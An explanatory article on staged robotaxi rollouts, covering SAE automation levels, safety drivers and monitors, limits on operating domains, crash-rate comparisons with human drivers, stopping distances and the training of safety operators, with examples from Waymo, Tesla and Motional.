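# Staged rollout of robotaxi services: safety monitors, invited riders and phased expansion

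## What a staged robotaxi rollout consists of

A robotaxi is a car that carries passengers for hire and is driven by an automated driving system, the hardware and software that does the whole driving task within stated limits. Passengers order it through an app. The largest American operator is Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet. It had 4,000 vehicles in 15 US cities in early December 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Uber, Hyundai-backed Motional remove safety drivers from Vegas robotaxis*.

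In a staged rollout, a company starts with a trained employee in the car, a small area and passengers it chooses, and relaxes each restriction as it grows more confident in the system. Waymo's rollout took most of a decade. Its large-scale tests began in a suburb of Phoenix in 2017, with a driver watching over each car. Other companies have followed a broadly similar course.

### Driver assistance and automated driving

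Engineers sort driving automation into six levels, numbered 0 to 5. SAE International, a vehicle-engineering body, defines them in its J3016 standard, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). Levels 2 and 4 matter most for robotaxis.

At Level 2 the car steers, accelerates and brakes, but the person in the driver's seat is still the driver. That person must watch the road the whole time and be ready to take over even if the car gives no warning.

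At Level 4, the system does all the driving inside its operating domain, meaning the roads, hours, speeds and weather in which the company allows it to drive. If something fails or the car reaches the edge of that domain, the system must bring the car to a safe stop without relying on a person to take over.

In an SAE International interview, *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation* (2021), Barbara Wendling, who chaired the committee behind J3016, discussed a car that does everything except that it sometimes gets things wrong, so someone has to keep paying attention. In her view, such a car has no automated driving system at all. Taken literally, that would seem to exclude every robotaxi prototype with an employee at the wheel. California's rules avoid this problem because they depend on what the company is trying to build. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Order to Adopt* covers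 vehicles designed with the goal of reaching Level 3, 4 or 5, and a person monitoring from inside does not change a test vehicle's status. Because the level describes the design, a Level 2 car with an attentive owner and a Level 4 prototype with an attentive employee can look identical to a passenger or a passer-by.

Level 4 cars cannot drive everywhere. In *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxis*, Deng and He (2026) describe the leading systems as largely at Level 4 but still constrained by complex traffic and bad weather.

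### The people who supervise

A safety operator is any trained person in the car whose job is to watch the system and intervene. A safety driver is an operator who sits in the driver's seat, with a steering wheel and pedals. A safety monitor sits elsewhere, usually in the front passenger seat, and has limited controls. When Tesla opened its service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, it left the driver's seat empty and put an employee in the front passenger seat. California's definition of a test driver requires the person to be positioned to do the whole driving task, so a monitor who can stop the car but not steer it would not qualify.

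Other staff work from outside the car. A remote assistant gives the system information, advice or a new goal, and the system keeps driving. A remote driver directly controls the steering, braking and acceleration. Wendling gives the example of a robotaxi stuck behind a double-parked vehicle that it can pass only by crossing a double yellow line. A person in the operations centre who sends the car instructions for getting past is assisting it. If the same person steers it past with a joystick, that is remote driving, and Wendling would class the car as Level 3 because it depends on a human to complete the task.

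### The four limits

A programme can restrict four things: who supervises, where and when the car drives, who may ride, and how many cars run.

Motional, a joint venture of Hyundai Motor Group, began a supervised pilot with the ride-hailing company Uber in Las Vegas in 2022, according to The Korea Times' *Hyundai-backed Motional launches fully driverless robotaxi service in Las Vegas* (2026). From March 2026, Uber customers there could ride in Motional cars with a human behind the wheel, and on 2 December the companies stopped putting anyone behind the wheel.

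Motional's new service still has a narrow operating domain. It covers the Las Vegas Strip, downtown and some shopping districts but not the airport or highways, according to CNA's *Hyundai-backed Motional launches driverless robotaxis on Uber in Las Vegas*. The operating domain also includes the hours of service. Tesla began running its driverless services in Texas and Florida around the clock only in mid-November 2026, months after most of them opened.

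Companies usually offer rides to employees first, then to invited riders (people they select from outside the company), and then to the public, often through a waiting list. Tesla introduced its Cybercab, a two-seat car with no steering wheel or pedals, at an invitation-only event in Austin on 3 September 2026 and opened it to public hailing shortly afterwards, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas* (2026). Waymo let people in gradually in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, where tens of thousands had signed up, according to Compton's *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (2026). Early rides may be free or paid. California lets members of the public ride in test vehicles if nobody pays, while Tesla charged its first invited riders in Austin a flat $4.20.

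Fleet size is an awkward limit to measure. In mid-November 2026 the Texas register of vehicles authorised for driverless operation listed 1,507 for Tesla and 1,321 for Waymo, but Teslarati's *Tesla's Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026) cautions that a registered car may not be carrying riders. Rides and miles are a better guide to exposure. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports 1,528,823 driverless Waymo rides in California in September 2026, or about 51,000 a day.

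A fleet may also be small for reasons other than safety. Motional put fewer than a dozen cars on Uber's app in December, and CNA reports that growth depends on a new vehicle platform and on cheaper sensors and computers. An outsider cannot tell from fleet size alone whether caution or cost is limiting it.

### How the limits combine into stages

These are the usual combinations. The fleet sizes are rough, and companies skip, merge or repeat rows.

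| Stage | Supervision | Roads and hours | Riders | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing with staff | Safety driver | Closed course, then selected streets | None, or employees | A handful to dozens |
| Supervised rides for selected people | Safety driver or safety monitor | One district, often with limited hours | Employees, then invited riders | Dozens |
| Supervised public rides | Safety driver or safety monitor | A larger part of the city | Anyone with the app | Dozens to hundreds |
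| Driverless testing | Remote staff only | A small area again | None, then employees | A handful |
| Driverless rides for selected people | Remote staff only | The same area, or slightly more | Invited riders | A handful to dozens |
| Paid public driverless rides | Remote staff only | Most of a city; freeways and airports often come late | Anyone with the app | A handful to thousands |

Some places require part of this sequence by law. In California, a company must test with a safety driver, then without one, before it can apply to deploy, according to *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles* (Fredly, 2026).

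Companies often shrink the service area and fleet again when they remove the safety operator. Motional began driverless rides with a handful of cars, although it expected its total fleet, including testing vehicles, to reach the hundreds by the end of 2026.

### Each limit can move by itself

The limits are separate, so a service described as "public" may still have a safety driver. Tesla sells rides to the public in the San Francisco Bay Area with a safety driver in every car, while its cars in Texas and Florida run with no employee inside.

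A "driverless" car can still be supervised remotely. Motional's remote staff never drive, its chief executive told Reuters, but they can tell a car to avoid a road, and passengers can reach a human through the app or the screen in the car. Tesla and much of the press use "unsupervised" for any car without a safety operator inside, so the word is best read as describing who is in the car, which leaves open how much remote help it gets. Outsiders can also find it hard to tell whether a car has a monitor inside. Tesla began running some Austin cars without monitors in January 2026, but in August Bonk (2026), in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*, could still say only that the whole fleet appeared to be running without them.

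Limits move backwards separately as well. Waymo opened California freeways to its robotaxis in November 2025. It paused freeway service in May 2026, partly because cars had tried to drive through construction sites, and resumed in July, as Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) recounts. After further incidents the California DMV barred it from the state's freeways on 11 November, and Waymo suspended driverless freeway rides everywhere else. Those rides had been available in five of its 13 operating areas, according to Scripps News' *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. (Waymo's count of operating areas differs from the count of cities.)

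After Waymo suspended driverless rides on US freeways, its cars continued to carry the public on ordinary streets with nobody at the wheel. Freeway testing continued with trained specialists in the driver's seat, Waymo said in WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026). The company had therefore returned to the first stage of a rollout on freeways while remaining at the last stage on ordinary streets.

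### What the stages are for

Staging has three safety purposes: preventing harm now, gathering evidence, and limiting the damage if the system is worse than the company believes. A restriction that serves one purpose may not help another, or may even work against it.

A staged rollout can prevent immediate harm by using safety drivers, who can brake in time to avoid a crash, and by keeping the cars off roads they handle badly. These measures work best against weaknesses the company knows about or suspects. Restricting who may ride prevents much less harm, because pedestrians and other drivers, who never agreed to take part, are as exposed as before.

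Gathering evidence means finding out how well the system drives before anyone relies on it. A safety driver makes this harder, because once the driver has braked, nobody can observe whether the car would have stopped unaided, and the company has to estimate. A narrow operating domain also limits the evidence, because the company cannot observe how its cars handle freeway roadworks while they stay off freeways.

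Readers also need to know which stage the evidence comes from. Motional has logged more than 1 million autonomous miles in Las Vegas, some of them with safety operators aboard, and CNA reports that the company declined to disclose the driverless share. Tesla's safety report, as cited by Teslarati, gives 608,130 miles in Dallas without a safety monitor up to 18 October 2026. The Tesla figure is smaller and self-reported, but it is more useful for judging driverless operation.

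The remaining purpose is to guard against a mistake in the company's own judgement, mainly through the fleet limit. Cars in a fleet typically share software, so they can have the same fault. In one of the incidents behind California's freeway ban, three Waymo cars entered the same closed construction zone.

Suppose, for illustration, that an undetected fault causes one serious crash per million miles, and each car drives 100 miles a day. A fleet of ten cars would drive 1,000 miles a day and have such a crash about once every 1,000 days. A fleet of 4,000 would drive 400,000 miles a day and have one every two and a half days. If the company needs two weeks after the first crash to find the cause and stop the cars, the large fleet would have five or six more crashes in that time on average, while the small one would most likely have none.

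Capping a robotaxi fleet at a small size limits the damage a rare fault can do, but it also limits the evidence the company collects. Ten cars could run for years without revealing the fault. This is the main argument for growing a fleet in steps, with a pause to examine the results before each increase.

### Where the main programmes stood in late 2026

Stages can change within weeks, so each entry is dated. The entries for the Chinese operators Apollo Go (owned by Baidu), Pony.ai and WeRide describe January 2026 and rely largely on Deng and He. The entry for Nuro, which supplies the driving system for Lucid cars offered through Uber, is based on the companies' announcement that month. All four may have changed stage since then. Amazon owns Zoox.

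| Programme | Stage and extent | As of |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Paid public driverless rides in 15 US cities; driverless freeway rides suspended | December 2026 |
| Tesla | Paid public driverless rides in eight areas of Texas and Florida; public rides with a safety driver in the San Francisco Bay Area | November 2026 |
| Zoox | Paid public driverless rides in Las Vegas, also through Uber's app | November 2026 |
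| Motional | Paid public driverless rides in parts of Las Vegas, with fewer than a dozen cars | December 2026 |
| Nuro with Lucid and Uber | Testing with safety operators in the San Francisco Bay Area | January 2026 |
| Baidu (Apollo Go) | Paid public rides in several Chinese cities, driverless in Wuhan; 17 million rides by November 2025 | January 2026 |
| Pony.ai | Paid public rides in several Chinese cities, with a citywide permit for driverless service in Shenzhen | January 2026 |
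| WeRide | Public rides in China; driverless service with Uber in Abu Dhabi | January 2026 |

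## Limiting where and when the cars drive

A company that starts in a small area has to define that area in rules a computer can apply. Under SAE's J3016 standard, the company chooses the limits of its operating domain, which can cover place, hours and weather, and can also require or rule out particular features of the road and traffic.

### Writing the operating domain

The first limits are usually on road type and speed. A cautious operator might start with streets that have a speed limit of 35 miles an hour or less and exclude freeways and railway crossings. The speed cap should also apply to roads the car has to cross, since a car waiting on a 25-mph side street may need to judge a gap in traffic moving at 50 mph.

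Junctions need their own rules because turning left across oncoming traffic without a green arrow, which American engineers call an unprotected left, is much harder than driving straight through. A company can ban its cars from making that turn but still let them drive through the junction.

Limited hours can keep the cars from driving in the dark, in school-run traffic or among drunk drivers in the early morning. The hours may also just match staff shifts. If service ends at midnight, the rule has to specify whether a ride ordered at 11:55 may finish after midnight.

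Weather limits work best when they can be measured, such as a minimum distance at which the sensors must detect a pedestrian. Engineers can test whether the sensors meet that limit, whereas dispatchers may disagree about what counts as "heavy rain."

Pick-up points need separate approval because a car that can drive past a hotel may have nowhere legal to stop there, or no room for passengers to open the doors. The company can either approve each stopping place in advance or let riders choose any suitable kerb.

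The map in a rider's app doesn't show most of the limits on where and when the cars drive. Anyone judging a rollout should ask for the full operating domain, including banned manoeuvres and weather thresholds.

### How the car keeps to the limits

The outer boundary is the easiest limit to enforce. Engineers draw it on the car's digital map as a geofence, and the booking app rejects any pick-up or destination outside it.

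Operators also need to restrict driving within the service boundary, because the area may include a freeway or a difficult junction. Routing software typically represents a city as short stretches of road joined by permitted movements. If engineers delete a movement, such as a left turn at one junction, the software has to find another route, perhaps with three right turns. The detour takes the car past extra corners and crossings, so a ban can replace one large hazard with several smaller ones. Staff can also change the permitted roads during the day, as Motional's remote staff do when they tell a car to avoid a street.

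Dispatchers can watch the forecast and stop accepting rides before a storm arrives. The car also has to estimate conditions from its own sensors, because a shower can hit one district and miss the next. Service needs to stop before conditions reach the worst weather the car can handle. If trips last up to 20 minutes, a car that picks up a passenger just as the weather reaches that limit may spend 20 minutes driving beyond it.

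A Level 4 car that crosses a limit must come to a safe stop, which J3016 calls reaching a minimal risk condition. The car may have time to reach a side street if rain is getting heavier, but if a major component fails, it may have to stop in its lane, where another vehicle could hit it. Motional's cars have backup steering, braking and communications to keep them under control after such a failure, according to Hyundai Motor Group's *Motional's Las Vegas Robotaxi Pilot*.

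Even a routine stop can go wrong. On Tesla's first day in Austin, a passenger tested the pull-over button and the car briefly stopped in the middle of the road, according to Transport Topics' *Tesla's Modest Robotaxi Rollout Staged for Retail Investors* (2025).

All these measures depend on the car detecting that it has reached a limit. Time and position are easy to check, but visibility is harder. The car may also not recognise that a road layout has changed overnight until it is driving through it.

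### Two starting domains

Tesla's opening domain in Austin on 22 June 2025 and Motional's driverless domain in Las Vegas on 2 December 2026 were both small, but the companies appear to have chosen them for different reasons.

Transport Topics' *Musk Moves Tesla's Robotaxi Launch 'Tentatively' to June 22* reports that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had told CNBC the company would confine the cars to the parts of Austin it considered safest to navigate. Juurikas (2025), in the newsletter EVWire, put the launch area at about 20 square miles. S&P Global's *Tesla launches driverless Model Y robo-taxi service in Austin with safety monitors* places it in South Austin, although CultureMap Austin had expected it to cover part of downtown.

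Tesla's invitations let the first riders request a trip between any two points in the mapped area, except airports, from 6 a.m. to midnight every day. Carscoops' *Tesla's Robotaxi Launch Comes With Strict Rules And A 'Safety Monitor'* reprinted the terms. Read literally, the hours applied to requests, so a car could still be driving after midnight. Carscoops thought the hours were partly due to the need for an employee in every car.

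Tesla's cars also avoided highways and complex major junctions, according to AutoGuide's *Tesla Robotaxis Are Officially On The Loose In Texas*. The riders' terms did not mention these two important restrictions.

Tesla stated in its terms only that service "may be limited or unavailable" in bad weather, while AutoGuide reported that the cars would run only in clear weather. CultureMap Austin explained that rain can obscure some of the cameras the cars rely on. Under its terms, Tesla could suspend service whenever it liked, but outsiders could not tell when it should have done so.

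Motional's chief executive, Laura Major, said that the company was prioritising the places with the most rider demand, according to a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times. Its Las Vegas service area is therefore closer to a list of destinations than to a single bounded area. It covers downtown, designated pick-up points on the Strip, and certain shopping and entertainment areas, but not the airport or highways, which Tesla's service area also left out. When the supervised service opened in March, Major (2026), in *Motional Robotaxis Now Available on Uber in Las Vegas*, described hundreds of kerbside stopping places downtown alone.

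The pick-up points are a demanding part of this domain. Taxis and ride-hailing cars on the Strip must use set zones instead of pulling over at the kerb, and Hyundai Motor Group describes these zones as often among the most chaotic parts of the city's traffic. Major lists people, luggage, shuttles, vehicle doors and other autonomous vehicles among the obstacles there. Both companies have a commercial reason to stress the difficulty, but there are clearly easier places to begin than a crowded casino entrance. Hyundai does count Las Vegas's stable weather among the city's advantages.

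CNA and The Straits Times report neither operating hours nor a weather rule for Motional's driverless service, so only place and road type allow a proper comparison. On those, Tesla began with the easier task. It was also at an earlier stage: it was starting supervised rides, while Motional had spent almost nine months running a supervised service in the same city. A small domain can therefore be a gentle introduction or a hard test, and its area in square miles does not reveal which. (Tesla has since moved well beyond its first streets, and announced in June 2026 that its driverless service covered the whole Austin metropolitan area, according to CNA's *Tesla rolls out unsupervised robotaxis in Austin*.)

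### What a small domain achieves

The main benefit is that the cars face fewer kinds of hazard. A car that stays off freeways never has to merge at 65 mph. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) reports no actual or simulated case of a car leaving the road, hitting a fixed object or rolling over, in records that included 6.1 million miles with trained operators aboard. Such crashes account for 27% of US road deaths. Waymo attributed the result to the system's reliability within its operating domain. The limits of that domain probably helped too, since many of those deaths happen on fast rural roads and Waymo was driving mainly in the suburbs of Phoenix.

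Slower streets also make the remaining crashes less severe. A car's kinetic energy rises with the square of its speed, so at 65 mph it carries nearly seven times as much as at 25 mph. If a car has to stop in its lane, the danger from traffic behind it is much lower on a residential street than on a freeway.

In a compact area, staff can reach a stranded car quickly. If Tesla's 20-square-mile area had been a square with a depot in the middle, no car would have been more than about 3.2 miles from the depot in a straight line.

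The cars also drive the same streets repeatedly. If the area had 300 miles of street, ten cars each driving 100 miles a day would cover the average street more than three times a day, and engineers would soon learn which junctions were awkward. This is useful evidence for running a service on those streets, but engineers can learn little about one junction from a thousand passes through another with a different layout.

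### What it cannot exclude

A company can choose where and when its cars drive, but it has much less control over who and what they encounter there. Children are present in almost any area worth serving. Keeping the cars off school streets at the start and end of the day doesn't help a child who runs out between parked cars on a Saturday, for whom low speed is the better protection.

An emergency can block a permitted street within minutes. The car then has to respond to hoses, flares and hand signals, and firefighters need to know how to deal with the car. Austin's fire and transport departments ask robotaxi companies for guides on this. Fortune (2025) reported that, about a month before Tesla's launch, neither department had received the company's guides, although Tesla had assured the city that they were coming.

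Roadworks cause a similar problem. Hyundai Motor Group notes that lane markings in Las Vegas can disappear overnight. Even if a city publishes its planned closures, a crew may put out cones before anyone updates the map.

Other road users may also break the rules. In Waymo's 2020 data, its car ran into the back of another vehicle only once, and that collision was simulated. The other driver had cut in and braked immediately, which Waymo considered consistent with deliberate antagonism.

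Bad weather can start suddenly while cars are carrying passengers, so the cars need to cope for at least a few minutes with conditions in which the company would not start a trip.

Limiting the cars to an easy area does not prevent the system's own mistakes either. Hetzner (2025) reports in *Tesla robotaxi finally launches but hiccups include long wait times* that one of Tesla's cars drove in the wrong lane on the service's first day in Austin.

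### Why crash rates from easy streets mislead

Restricting the cars to easy streets also distorts comparisons with human drivers. In the following invented example, a city has two types of road. People drive half their miles on each, while the robotaxis drive 90% of theirs on quiet streets.

| Crashes per million miles | Quiet streets | Busy roads | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers, citywide | 2 | 8 | 5.0 |
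| Robotaxis | 3 | 10 | 3.7 |
| Human drivers with the robotaxis' mix of roads | 2 | 8 | 2.6 |

The robotaxis' overall crash rate is 26% below the citywide human average, but they crash more often than people on both types of road. If people drove the same mix of roads as the robotaxis, their rate would be 2.6. The robotaxis' rate is 42% higher than that.

The distortion can also work against the robotaxis. Freeways generally have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, so a human average that includes freeway miles can make a fleet that never uses freeways look worse than it is.

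Company totals often lack the detail needed to correct for the types of road the cars drove on. Hyundai Motor Group says that Motional has driven more than 2 million autonomous miles without an at-fault crash. To judge that record, an outsider would need to know how many of those miles were on each type of road and how often human drivers have at-fault crashes on the same roads.

### How recent studies adjust the comparison

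The best-known studies use Waymo's data, and Waymo employees wrote several of them. Kusano and colleagues (2024) compared 7.1 million driverless miles with human benchmarks. They found a 55% lower rate of police-reported crashes and an 80% lower rate of crashes with any reported injury. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) notes that Kusano and colleagues corrected for vehicle type, road type and underreporting. A road-type correction restricts or reweights the human figures to match the roads the robotaxis use. The underreporting correction is necessary because people don't report many minor crashes to the police.

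A 2025 follow-up by Kusano and colleagues covered 56.7 million miles and divided the crashes into eleven types. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026). Avoiding the hardest intersections could contribute to that reduction, but staying off freeways could not explain it.

Insurance studies adjust for location. Di Lillo and colleagues (2024) compared liability claims involving Waymo's cars with a human benchmark calibrated by zip code. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing* reports that in the extension to 25.3 million miles across San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin, the reductions were 88% for property-damage claims and 92% for bodily-injury claims. Against newer human-driven cars with modern driver assistance, the reductions were still 86% and 90%. But zip codes are a coarse correction, because one code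 can contain both a six-lane road and a cul-de-sac.

Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, compared automated cars in San Francisco with human ride-hail drivers in the same city, whose work resembles a robotaxi's. Supervised automated cars crashed about as often as the human drivers. Waymo's driverless cars crashed less often, while those of Cruise, General Motors' now-defunct robotaxi company, crashed significantly more often. Location alone is therefore unlikely to explain Waymo's result, although two fleets in the same city may work in different districts and at different hours.

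*Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares the mix of crash types without using mileage, so it cannot show whether a fleet crashes less often overall. The choice of roads still affects the comparison, because a fleet that never enters a freeway will have no freeway crashes.

Researchers must also choose which human drivers to use as the standard. In *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), the company observed that a driving test covers only basic skills in normal conditions. It instead sought a benchmark based on a "nominal safe driver" and compared collision rates by severity and operating domain.

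Separating the results by domain becomes more important as a service grows. Waymo had reported 170.7 million driverless miles in four metropolitan areas by the end of 2025, but its robotaxi service had expanded to California's freeways only that November. The total was therefore little evidence of how safely the cars drove on freeways.

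## Choosing the supervisor's seat and controls

A safety operator can correct a mistake only with the controls within reach. An operator in the driver's seat has a steering wheel, pedals and a gear selector. An operator in the front passenger seat has only the controls the company has added, which may be just a stop button.

### Four arrangements

The table shows what the person in the car can do about four kinds of failure, assuming they notice in time. Staying alert enough to notice is a separate problem.

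| Person in the car | Brakes too late | Steers into a hazard | Stops in a dangerous place | Fails to move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One safety driver | Brakes as hard as necessary | Steers away | Drives somewhere safer | Drives on |
| Safety driver and second crew member | Same, perhaps after an earlier warning | Same, perhaps after an earlier warning | Same, while the second person calls for help | Same |
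| Safety monitor with a stop button | Stops the car, as hard as the button allows | Stops the car but cannot change its path | Calls remote staff or changes seats | Calls remote staff or changes seats |
| Attendant without controls | Nothing in time | Nothing in time | Calls remote staff and helps the riders | Calls remote staff |

A lone safety driver can correct all four failures but also has to watch the system's display and remember what to report. A second crew member adds no controls but watches the screens, takes notes and calls out hazards so that the driver can concentrate on the road. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry programme affiliated with SAE, recommends at least two people in the car during early testing. In its guidance on test drivers, AVSC (2019) asks companies to give each person set duties but let everyone raise any concern.

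A monitor's usefulness depends on the controls as well as the seat. Driving-school cars often have a second brake pedal on the passenger's side, and a robotaxi company could fit one for its monitors. Monitors could then brake as hard as a driver, but they couldn't steer or move the car out of the way.

An attendant might help with luggage or seat belts but has no more control over the car than the riders do. In Tesla's Cybercab, for example, riders can press a button between the dome lights to request an immediate pull-over, which also ends the ride and connects them to support staff, according to the *Cybercab Rider Guide*. The car still has to find a place to stop, so the button is little help against an imminent crash. An attendant is not a safety operator, so a company should count miles driven with an attendant but no safety operator as driverless. Riders may not realise which one is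 in the car, because an employee in the front passenger seat looks the same in either role.

### How far the car travels before it stops

Suppose a car travelling at 30 mph (13.4 metres per second) fails to slow for an obstacle. If the supervisor takes 1.5 seconds to react, the car covers 20 metres before the brakes come on. Its braking distance is the square of its speed divided by twice its deceleration. If a safety driver brakes hard, at 7 m/s², the car needs another 13 metres to stop, for a total of 33. If a monitor's button triggers a gentler stop, at 3 m/s², it needs another 30 metres, for a total of 50.

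If the supervisor starts to react 33 metres from the obstacle, the safety driver can just stop in time, but with the gentler stop the car hits the obstacle at about 23 mph.

These braking rates are assumptions, not measurements of any company's cars. A company could make its button brake just as hard, but this would throw passengers forward and give the traffic behind less time to react. Reaction times may also differ, because a driver's foot may already be over the brake, while a monitor may have to look down to find a button on a touchscreen. At 30 mph, every extra half-second adds nearly 7 metres to the stopping distance.

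Steering matters more as speed rises. Suppose the driver can avoid an obstacle by moving 2 metres sideways, turning one way and then back at a sideways acceleration of 4 m/s². This takes 1.4 seconds at any speed.

| Distance travelled | At 30 mph | At 65 mph |
|---|---|---|
| During a 1.5-second reaction | 20 m | 44 m |
| Then, braking at 7 m/s² | 13 m | 60 m |
| Or, stopping at 3 m/s² | 30 m | 141 m |
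| Or, moving 2 m sideways | 19 m | 41 m |

At 30 mph, hard braking takes less distance than the swerve, so a monitor with a real brake but no steering wheel would be at little disadvantage when the obstacle is straight ahead. At 65 mph, the swerve takes less distance than even hard braking, and less than a third as much as the gentler stop. Only someone at the wheel can swerve, though swerving needs free space beside the car and can itself cause a crash.

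### When stopping is the wrong response

A stop button can brake a car but cannot steer it back on course. If the car drifts towards a cyclist riding alongside, braking may come too late, and the wheels will still point towards the cyclist. If the car has crossed into the oncoming lane, stopping leaves it there.

Fortune describes a video from Tesla's first day in Austin in which the car hesitated at an intersection, entered a lane meant for oncoming traffic, and then crossed a double yellow line to reach a left-turn lane. A safety driver could have steered the car back, but a monitor who pressed a stop button would have left it facing oncoming traffic, so letting it continue may have been safer.

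Stopping can also go from safe to dangerous within a second or two. A car that stops before a railway crossing can avoid a collision with a train, but if it stops slightly later it can end up on the tracks and be hit. Hetzner (2025), in *‘Elon is gambling’*, cited a Tesla robotaxi that drove towards an oncoming train as evidence that the cars still needed a human aboard.

Sudden stops also endanger people behind the car. Another Tesla robotaxi braked hard after passing police vehicles that were not directly in its way. Fortune reported that Ed Niedermeyer, who has written a book about Tesla, filmed the ride and called its two near-stops "downright unsafe." The system braked on its own, but a monitor who stopped a car in the same place would put the traffic behind in the same danger.

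A monitor's instructions should distinguish between stopping in the lane and pulling over. Stopping in the lane is quicker but leaves the car in traffic. Pulling over gets it out of the way, but a system that may have failed has to keep driving while it looks for a space. In April 2026 a Tesla robotaxi in Dallas missed a turn and tried to pull over on a highway until a person intervened, according to a machine-written summary in an incident database, OECD's *Tesla Robotaxi Malfunctions on Dallas Highway, Raising Safety Concerns* (2026). Companies and officials also need common terms for these events, and AVSC (2025) published a classification of stopped conditions to provide them.

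### What Tesla's monitors could do

Tesla's service in Austin is the best-known example of passenger-seat monitoring. Much of the public evidence about the monitors' controls comes from riders' videos.

Those videos show that the monitors had a "Stop in Lane" button on the central touchscreen. According to Teslarati, the first filmed intervention came during a ride by Tesla investor Dave Lee, when a monitor pressed the button because a UPS truck was parking in front of the car. Teslarati wrote that the car seemed a little confused, while Futurism reported that it nearly hit the truck, which was backing into the space the car was entering.

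The function of the door-handle button is less certain. Monitors in the videos kept a hand near the button, which normally opens the door, and observers inferred that Tesla had turned it into an emergency stop. Musk replied with laughing emojis to a video mocking the theory and did not explain what the monitors were doing, according to Torque News. Some Tesla owners then pressed the same button in their own cars while using Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's driver-assistance software, and found that it did nothing, but Tesla could have programmed its robotaxis differently.

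Tesla's instructions to emergency crews make the theory more plausible. Its *Robotaxi First Responder Interaction Plan* (2025) explains that a robotaxi is designed to leave autonomous mode and park when someone opens a cabin door or a passenger's seat belt comes undone. It advises crews to leave a door open so that autonomous mode does not re-engage. But these instructions are for immobilising a car at the scene of an incident, so they don't establish what the button did in a moving car or how hard the car would brake.

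The monitors' limits were clearest when a car failed to move. In June 2025, one monitor changed seats and drove a car out of a tight parking lot, an incident Futurism also covered. Later that summer, a car got stuck in a turning lane on a ride filmed by the investment company ARK Invest. The monitor got out in the middle of the road, moved to the driver's seat and made the left turn, according to Jalopnik's *Tesla's Austin Robotaxi Rollout Is About Looking Good And Little Else*. Traffic was light, but on a busier road, getting out to make a correction that takes a safety driver a few seconds could have put the monitor in serious danger.

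Tesla may have been able to move the car without anyone changing seats. According to the plan it gave first responders, its staff can move a car remotely. Futurism said it was unclear why a remote operator had not taken over in the parking lot.

Tesla extended the Austin service to highways on 1 September 2025 and moved the monitor to the driver's seat, according to Electrek's *Tesla moves ‘Robotaxi’ safety monitor from passenger to driver’s seat*. Higher speeds are one obvious reason for the move. Electrek also suspected a legal reason, because a Texas law on automated vehicles took effect the same day. Electrek argued that having a person in the driver's seat made the service Level 2, so Tesla would not have to meet the law's requirements for Level 4.

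This is Electrek's inference, and part of it is doubtful. Putting someone in the driver's seat doesn't lower a system's SAE level, because the level describes the system's design. Tesla had also described its robotaxis as Level 4 in the first-responder plan, dated 21 August, eleven days before the change. The timing is consistent with either motive, or both.

When Tesla began running some Austin cars without anyone in the front seats in January 2026, employees followed in separate cars, according to Hurd (2026) in *The Tesla Robotaxis Roaming Austin ‘Without Safety Monitors’ Are Accompanied by Cars*. BGR's *Tesla's Robotaxis No Longer Have Safety Drivers In This US City* repeated claims that these employees might take remote control but noted that nobody had confirmed the second car's purpose. BGR also described a reported software lock that makes these robotaxis ignore anyone who pulls on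 the steering wheel. If the lock works as described, a passenger could not steer the car, even in an emergency.

### Selecting and training safety operators

The main American guidance is SAE International's J3018, *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing of Prototype Automated Driving System (ADS)-Operated Vehicles* (2020), which covers people who can take over all the driving. The December 2020 edition was still current in June 2026. In that edition, SAE incorporated AVSC's 2019 guidance and upgraded J3018 from an information report to a recommended practice.

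AVSC takes its definition of an in-vehicle test driver from an earlier edition of J3018. The driver must be able to respond to hazards by braking, accelerating, steering and selecting a gear. This definition, like California's, excludes a monitor who can only stop the car. A company using such monitors can use much of AVSC's advice, but it needs its own rules for when to stop the car and when to let it continue.

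AVSC recommends selecting test drivers who have held a licence for at least three years and have had no serious driving violations in the past three years. Candidates should also pass a driving assessment, a drug test and a criminal background check. Interviewers should look for an interest in technology without naive confidence in it, because a test driver has to keep expecting failures even when they are rare.

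Training starts in a classroom and on a closed course, where candidates learn to handle the car themselves, including in evasive manoeuvres. They then study the system's sensors and limitations and practise with it switched on. Trainers introduce faults that require a takeover, but AVSC warns against ever doing this on public roads. Candidates must pass written and practical tests before they drive in traffic under supervision. SAE International advises pairing novices with experienced testers so that the novices learn how to react in different situations.

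AVSC recommends that training continue after the driver qualifies, with briefings at least daily on software changes and known limitations, and periodic re-evaluation of driving skills. Drivers may not use personal devices, and AVSC suggests a 15-minute break after every two hours of automated driving as a starting point. It also recommends monitoring the driver's alertness.

AVSC makes safety the test driver's only responsibility, so drivers should never delay a takeover to finish a test run. They should learn to anticipate errors and take control before a situation becomes unsafe. After the trip, the crew should document every unplanned intervention and its outcome. Under J3018, companies should report unexpected behaviour accurately and consistently so that engineers can find the cause.

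Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in automated vehicle safety, considers J3018 an excellent starting point but thinks it has too little on measuring whether safety drivers reduce risk. In *SAE J3018 for operational safety* (2024), he argues that companies should measure this instead of assuming that training is enough. An outside audit can help with the procedures. In 2021, AVSC announced that the certification company TÜV SÜD had audited how Argo AI, a self-driving developer that has since closed, selected, trained and oversaw its test drivers. But drivers can still react too late even when a company follows good procedures.

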